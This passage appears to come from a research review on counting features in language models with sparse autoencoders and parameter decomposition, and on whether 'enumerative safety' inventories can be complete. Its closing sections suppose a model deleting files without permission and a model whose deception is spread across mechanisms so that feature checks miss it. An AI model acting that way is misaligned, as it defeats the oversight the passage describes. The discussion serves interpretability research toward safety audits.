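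More broadly, related latents should stop sharing components once the molecules have broken up. Peng and colleagues compared 22 latents for "a" and for two-letter prefixes starting with "a". The median similarity between their directions fell from 0.14 in an SAE of size 32,768 to 0.01 in one of size 131,072. But the larger SAE also had twice as many active latents, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of sparsity. Sparsity also seems to explain why the latent for the prefix "a" vanishes.

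### Tests on two embedding models

The theory makes three predictions that researchers can test without knowing the atomic features. Many latents in a small SAE should have counterparts in all larger ones. SAEs trained on different texts should share the latents for features common in both. Large enough SAEs should contain both general and specific latents.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and on llama-embed-nemotron-8b, an open-weight model from Nvidia. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. The researchers trained the SAEs on vectors from about 90 million texts.

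For the first prediction, they counted persistent latents, meaning those whose directions have a match in every larger SAE. The table gives the counts behind the figure of about 70% at size 4,096, and the counts for two other sizes. The last column shows again how many latents matched when only the random seed changed.

| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Same size, new seed, Gemini |
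|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) | 470 (92%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) | 3,564 (87%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) | 17,856 (54%) |

The share of latents that persist falls at a dictionary size of 32,768, but changing only the seed has almost as large an effect at that size. So most of the latents that fail to persist there may reflect chance differences between training runs more than the growth of the dictionary. At 512, nearly all the latents reappear when only the seed changes, but about 40% don't persist when the dictionary grows, as one would expect if many of them are molecules. The shares at different sizes aren't fully comparable, because a latent in the smallest SAE must have a match in eight larger SAEs to count as persistent, while a latent in the SAE of size 32,768 needs a match in only two.

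The theory also implies that common features should persist more often than rare ones. In SAEs with at least 16,384 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. One pair of collections separated Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest, and another pair split the datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. By comparison, usually about 1% of the directions from principal component analysis matched, and never more than 15%.

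Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate them a great deal. The match rate itself, 26% to 59%, is more informative than the comparison. It shows that a substantial set of latents doesn't depend on the collection, but 41% to 74% of latents had no match. This is consistent with the recovery principle, since each collection has its own common features.

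For the third prediction, the researchers used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and living things. The hierarchy of living things ran from kingdoms, such as animals and plants, down to genera. For each category, they chose the single latent that best detected it on half of the data and tested it on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Large SAEs therefore didn't lose general latents as they gained specific ones.

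Two details of the test make the result less impressive. A larger SAE has more candidates for each category, which gives it an advantage even with separate test data. Also, none of the SAEs could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers had to use questions such as "what continent is Paris in". Those questions may have led the model to compute something it would not otherwise have represented.

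### What the tests leave open

Most of the dispute is about the internal layers of language models rather than embeddings. An embedding summarises a whole text so that it can be compared with other texts, while an internal layer also holds temporary information that later layers need to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues call testing internal layers a natural next step.

They also increased the number of active latents with size, from 32 to 128. This follows from the theory, because they think small SAEs with too few active latents learn molecules, but it means that size and the number of active latents changed together. As a check, they retrained three of the smaller SAEs with 128 active latents and compared them with the same larger SAEs. At size 4,096, persistence fell from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. These results still support the prediction, but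 the 70% figure depends partly on how the researchers set the sparsity.

The matching threshold matters too. A cosine similarity of 0.7 in a space of thousands of dimensions is far higher than chance would produce, so the matches are real. But a molecule made mostly of one atom could match that atom even though it contains others. In hierarchies, the threshold could also miss latents that fire in the same pattern but point in different directions.

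More fundamentally, persistence doesn't show that a latent is atomic, because common combinations could also persist, such as the nine coloured shapes with on/off strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the SAE objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular structure is a separate goal. Researchers can check recovery in artificial data, where they know the right structure, but they don't know it for a language model. Peng and colleagues compared their SAEs with principal components and clusters, but not with SAEs trained on a network with random weights, which would have shown how much of the persistence comes from the text.

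The tests also give no estimate of *M*, because the number of persistent latents for Gemini rose with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, with no sign of levelling off. Peng and colleagues also matched latents between the two models. With 131,072 latents in each SAE, they found about 11,000 pairs whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 with at least 0.5. They speculate that different models may share one set of "platonic atoms", in which case *M* would describe human text as much as any network. But the number of matched pairs also rose with dictionary size, so it can't be used to estimate *M* either.

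### Does this contradict the "no canonical units" result?

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size lets an SAE learn a unique and complete set of atomic features. Much of what they found is compatible with the atomic theory. If *M* is far larger than the dictionary of any SAE yet trained, every SAE is incomplete, and larger ones should contain latents that smaller ones lack, as the stitching experiments found. They don't rule out canonical units, and they note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their evidence is also about what SAEs find, not what a network could contain, which is the subject of the uniqueness theorem.

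Leask and colleagues expect larger SAEs to learn more combinations, because combinations are sparser. They therefore recommend choosing a size to suit the task and looking for other ways to find canonical units. Peng and colleagues instead expect larger SAEs to break combinations into atoms, provided that enough latents can be active, so they recommend training larger SAEs.

Leask and colleagues broke a latent for Einstein from a large SAE into parts that resemble the latents of a much smaller one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, breaking the "transform" latent from a small SAE into latents from a much larger one. Neither decomposition shows which latents are the atoms. If one direction is the sum of two others, each of those two is also the sum minus the other, so the equation alone doesn't make any of the three more basic.

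Sparsity may explain part of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty constant, and the L0 of their GPT-2 SAEs rose only slightly while the dictionary grew 128-fold. The atomic theory predicts that SAEs with too few active latents will learn latents that combine features, and Peng and colleagues argue that this happened in the large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers could test this directly by training SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with an L0 that rises with dictionary size, then repeating the meta-SAE experiment. If the atomic theory is right, the latents of the largest SAEs should become harder to break down.

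## What can be counted instead, and does a safety inventory need a total?

Nobody has a total number of features for a large model, but researchers can report other numbers. For each one, they specify some of the choices that make a total ambiguous, such as how much error to allow or what the count is for.

### The effective number of features

One option is to give busy latents more weight than quiet ones. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) add up each latent's activation strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent *i* a share $p_i$. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

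$$F_{eff} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten latents with equal shares give a result of 10, while four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Rare and weak latents add less to the result, so no cut-off between alive and dead latents is needed.

The effective number still depends on how finely the SAE divides things. If two latents with shares of 0.35 each replace the largest one, the effective number rises from 2.6 to 4.2. Splitting a latent with share *p* into *m* equal parts multiplies it by $m^p$. For the coloured shapes, the effective number is six with one code and nine with the other.

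Bereska and colleagues compare this problem to measuring a coastline with an ever finer ruler. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three small parity tasks (deciding whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones), then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on it. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective number of features levelled off as the number of latents grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing at every size, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. A researcher can therefore get a stable number, but only by knowing which penalties are reasonable. Here the number can be checked against the parity tasks, which limit how many meaningful features there can be, but no such check is available for a language model.

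The researchers also tested the measure on 100 toy networks, each squeezing 20 features into 5 neurons. They calculated the effective number directly from each network's weights and again from an SAE. The two values had a correlation of 0.94, so they tended to rise and fall together, but they could still differ in size.

The best evidence that the number can be meaningful in absolute terms comes from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The effective number settled at about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. When the researchers compressed the networks into fewer dimensions than that, performance got worse and then collapsed.

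For most purposes, Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured in the same way, and they don't treat the result as a literal count. For example, they found that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, reduced the effective number of features by up to half.

In one layer of the language model Pythia 70M, about 21,000 latents fired at least sometimes. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in its text and 10,000 in a caption. If the lower figure is right, an extra latent with a millionth of the total activity would raise it by only about 0.03. A dangerous feature that was rarely active would therefore barely change the effective number.

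### How many latents pass a test?

Researchers can also count the latents that are relevant to a particular question, with a limit on false positives. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for latents that help to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The SAE had 32,768 latents and came from a middle layer of Pythia 70M. With so many candidates, some will match the labels by chance. Enkhbayar's method allows for this:

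1. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activity on 4,096 sentences from reviews.
2. For each latent, generate a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about the labels.
3. Fit one classifier to the latents and knockoffs together. A latent's score is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
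4. An irrelevant latent is equally likely to score above or below zero. The number of latents that score below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score above $t$. Choose the smallest $t$ that keeps the estimated share of false positives at or below 10%.

The test selected 129 of the 512 latents, and on average at most about 13 of those should be false positives. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry relevant information and 75% do not. But a latent can also fail the test because there is too little evidence. Of the 512 scores, 332 were above zero and at most 180 were below it. If irrelevant latents fall equally on both sides of zero, at least 150 latents should be relevant.

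The 10% limit also assumes that the knockoffs closely resemble the latents. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero.

The test gives a definite count for a given SAE, set of labels and error rate, but it counts the latents that carry information about sentiment, not the latents that are real. A latent for Arabic script would probably fail even if it matched a feature of the network well. The count also depends on how the SAE divides its features. Two latents that each cover half of the positive reviews can both pass, but two identical latents should both fail because neither adds information to the other.

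### Error against dictionary size

Another option is to report a whole curve instead of choosing one dictionary size. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, with a fixed number *k* of active latents. They fitted this formula to the reconstruction error, where *n* is the dictionary size:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

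Guessing the average activation vector every time would give an error of 1. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on *n*, so it sets a floor on the error. The table gives the approximate dictionary sizes the formula implies.

| Active latents | Latents for an error of 0.4 | Latents for an error of 0.3 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 230,000 | 16 million | 0.20 |
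| 128 | 28,000 | 410,000 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 9,000 | 60,000 | 0.16 |

We can therefore say how many latents this kind of SAE needs for GPT-4 once we fix the error and *k*, but in this table alone the number ranges from 9,000 to 16 million depending on the values we choose. The curves also let us compare networks. With *k* fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

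Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggested that activation vectors may contain some unstructured noise. A control experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this. On random data, the error fell as dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activation vectors from GPT-2. Doubling the dictionary would remove about 3% of the error on random data and 16% on the real vectors.

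The floor can't be a strict limit, however. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild everything perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every direction. They call such a dictionary uninteresting because it has no structure. Shi and colleagues treat the floor as an extrapolation from the sizes tested. Curved manifolds, which Zaher and colleagues studied, may also explain the floor.

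Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the SAEs' reconstruction error. A linear function of the original activation vector predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in this error, depending on the SAE. In middle layers of Gemma 2, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant for a given L0. The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did.

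Engels and colleagues think the unpredictable part of the error contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret. The difference in variance is small, but if Engels and colleagues are right, we can't convert the remaining error into a number of missing features. For one Gemma layer, the fitted error at a million latents is about 0.22, of which 0.19 is the floor.

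Leaving out the unpredictable part made the model's predictions worse in proportion to the size of that part, so it isn't harmless noise. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it.

### Counting parts of the weights

SAEs divide up activation vectors, while parameter decomposition divides up the weights that produce them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix of a small language model as a sum:

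$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which detects one direction ($V_c$) in the matrix's input and writes another ($U_c$) to its output. The matrix $\Delta$ contains whatever the subcomponents leave out. Training looks for subcomponents that meet two conditions. Only a few should matter on any one input, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should barely change the model's output. An adversarial search looks for the removals that change the output most.

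The condition on removals makes it harder to split one mechanism into several. Suppose the network has a mechanism that writes *u* whenever it detects *v*, and we try to split it into two copies, one for emails and one for novels. On an email, the output should be the same whether the novel copy is on or off. But both copies detect *v*, so with both on, the network writes 2*u*. If we halve the strength of each copy, one copy alone writes only half of *u*. An SAE can split a latent this way without the problem, because its encoder keeps the novel latent off on emails.

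Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They varied the number of available subcomponents from about 19,000 to 156,000, but only 6,500 to 7,000 were in use each time, with roughly the same sparsity and accuracy. By contrast, when they trained transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The subcomponent count is probably the clearest example so far of a count that doesn't depend on the size the researcher chooses. They saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, although these were toy models and a smaller language model.

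Other choices still affect the number. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 includes subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens. If the cut-off is instead an average importance above one in a million, the researchers' main decomposition has 9,972. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism may span several, so counting mechanisms requires grouping subcomponents. That grouping depends on another setting, which the researchers did not tune carefully.

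A subcomponent can also merge separate mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network in which 64 circuits could combine into 8 subcomponents per layer while still meeting the method's criteria. They added a penalty on frequently used subcomponents to prevent this, but they saw signs that some still had two unrelated functions.

The argument against splitting also depends on the unused subcomponents being removable, which is only partly true. The researchers measured the damage from removals with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. A 20-step adversarial search produced a divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced 40, enough to ruin the predictions.

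Even if the number were stable, it would be a count of mechanisms, and one mechanism can serve many features. For example, two subcomponents in the model's second layer are used on nearly every token. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, whatever those tokens are about.

### Coverage without a total

Elhage and colleagues' strategy of ruling out behaviours by listing all features is often called enumerative safety. It requires coverage, meaning that every feature is either on the list or close enough to something on it. Knowing the total number of features would not be enough. If a model had exactly ten million features and we had checked all but one, the last could still be dangerous.

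A finite number of tests can cover an infinite family of features. Take the circle for times of the week again, and suppose we want to know whether the time ever makes the model likely to delete files without permission. If we know the probability can't change by more than 2 percentage points per day, we can test the model's representation of every hour. Any other time is within 30 minutes of one we tested, so its probability can differ by at most about 0.04 points. If no tested time gives a probability above 0.1%, no time gives one above about 0.14%.

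This is a claim that, at a stated resolution, no dangerous feature of a certain kind exists. We didn't have to decide how many features the circle contains to make it, but we did need a limit on how quickly behaviour changes between the points we tested. Without that limit, the model could misbehave during a single minute of the week and still pass every test.

Measuring coverage for a whole model is harder because different measures give different results. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. By one common measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the predictive performance that the model would lose if the vectors were set to zero. But with the reconstructions, the model predicted only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

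An SAE with a low reconstruction error may also fail to capture what drives the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers divided a model's vector for a concept into two parts. They chose the smaller part for its effect on the model's words, and it held 6 to 7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the matching part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder had this effect in 5% of trials. In this task, a dictionary could therefore explain more than 90% of the variance and still miss most of what determined the answer.

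### Features too rare to find

Rare features are a problem even with a good measure of coverage. Suppose we examine ten million random tokens and find no sign of a certain kind of feature. We can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than about 3 in 10 million tokens ($3/N$ for a sample of *N*). But it could still occur up to 300,000 times a day in a model that processes a trillion tokens a day.

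A feature present on one token in ten billion would almost certainly be missing from the sample, although it would occur about 100 times a day in the deployed model. An SAE with far fewer than ten billion alive latents would also be unlikely to have a latent for it, given the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found. The feature would have almost no effect on the average reconstruction error or the effective number of features.

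An honest claim that a kind of feature is absent therefore has to include a frequency and a source of text, such as "no feature of this kind occurs on more than 3 in 10 million tokens of ordinary web text". Even this offers little protection against someone who deliberately writes inputs that activate the feature, because a feature that never occurs in ordinary text could still occur as often as that person likes in their own messages.

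### What a list of features could leave out

A complete list of features would also have to include everything that matters about the model. It could do that only if everything the model represents takes the form of directions with simple meanings, which critics call the strong feature hypothesis. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that many concepts have directions, but finding many such directions doesn't show that models represent everything this way.

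One reason for doubt is that a system can behave as if it knows or wants something without representing it anywhere in particular. Bacteria act in ways that help them reproduce, but they have no internal symbol for reproduction. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of continuations favoured that move. The program records its choice somewhere, but the reason is spread over the whole search. If a language model's tendency to deceive worked like this, we could check every feature without finding it.

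Some of a network's internal quantities may also make no sense as properties of the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and you have to understand the program to know what the counter is for. A network could represent a counter as a direction, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate that direction might never work out what it does. Even a complete list of the network's features would then include one that the researcher didn't understand.

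These examples show that the strong hypothesis could fail, not that language models hide dangerous tendencies in this way. They also matter much more for proving that a dangerous tendency is absent than for finding one. A latent that reliably detects deception is useful even if the model can also deceive by other means.

### Choosing a task or aiming for completeness

Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. For safety, that would mean starting from a specific danger. Gao and colleagues ran tests that could serve as a model. They collected 61 labelled datasets for properties such as sentiment and language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. On GPT-2, larger dictionaries generally did better, but increasing the number of active latents helped only up to a point.

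With this approach, coverage has a known denominator, the 61 properties on the list. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It also loses one of the main attractions of listing everything, the chance to find dangers that nobody had thought to name.

Some researchers still aim for completeness. Peng and colleagues look to larger SAEs, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose building a full account from explanations of single texts. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could keep combining explanations, "eventually approaching a complete reverse engineering of the model".

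This is the best reply to the case against listing features, because it doesn't require a total in advance or assume that everything the model has learned has its own direction. A tendency spread over many mechanisms would still be part of the account. The subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original weights, so no part of a decomposed matrix is missing from the inventory. But a mechanism that no training text activated could be hidden in $\Delta$, or in a subcomponent that appeared to do nothing.

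Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine in this way. They suggest that it may only need to withstand the removals that researchers are likely to make, on the inputs they care about. This is a sensible standard for studying or editing a model, but a safety guarantee would also have to cover inputs that nobody had thought to try.
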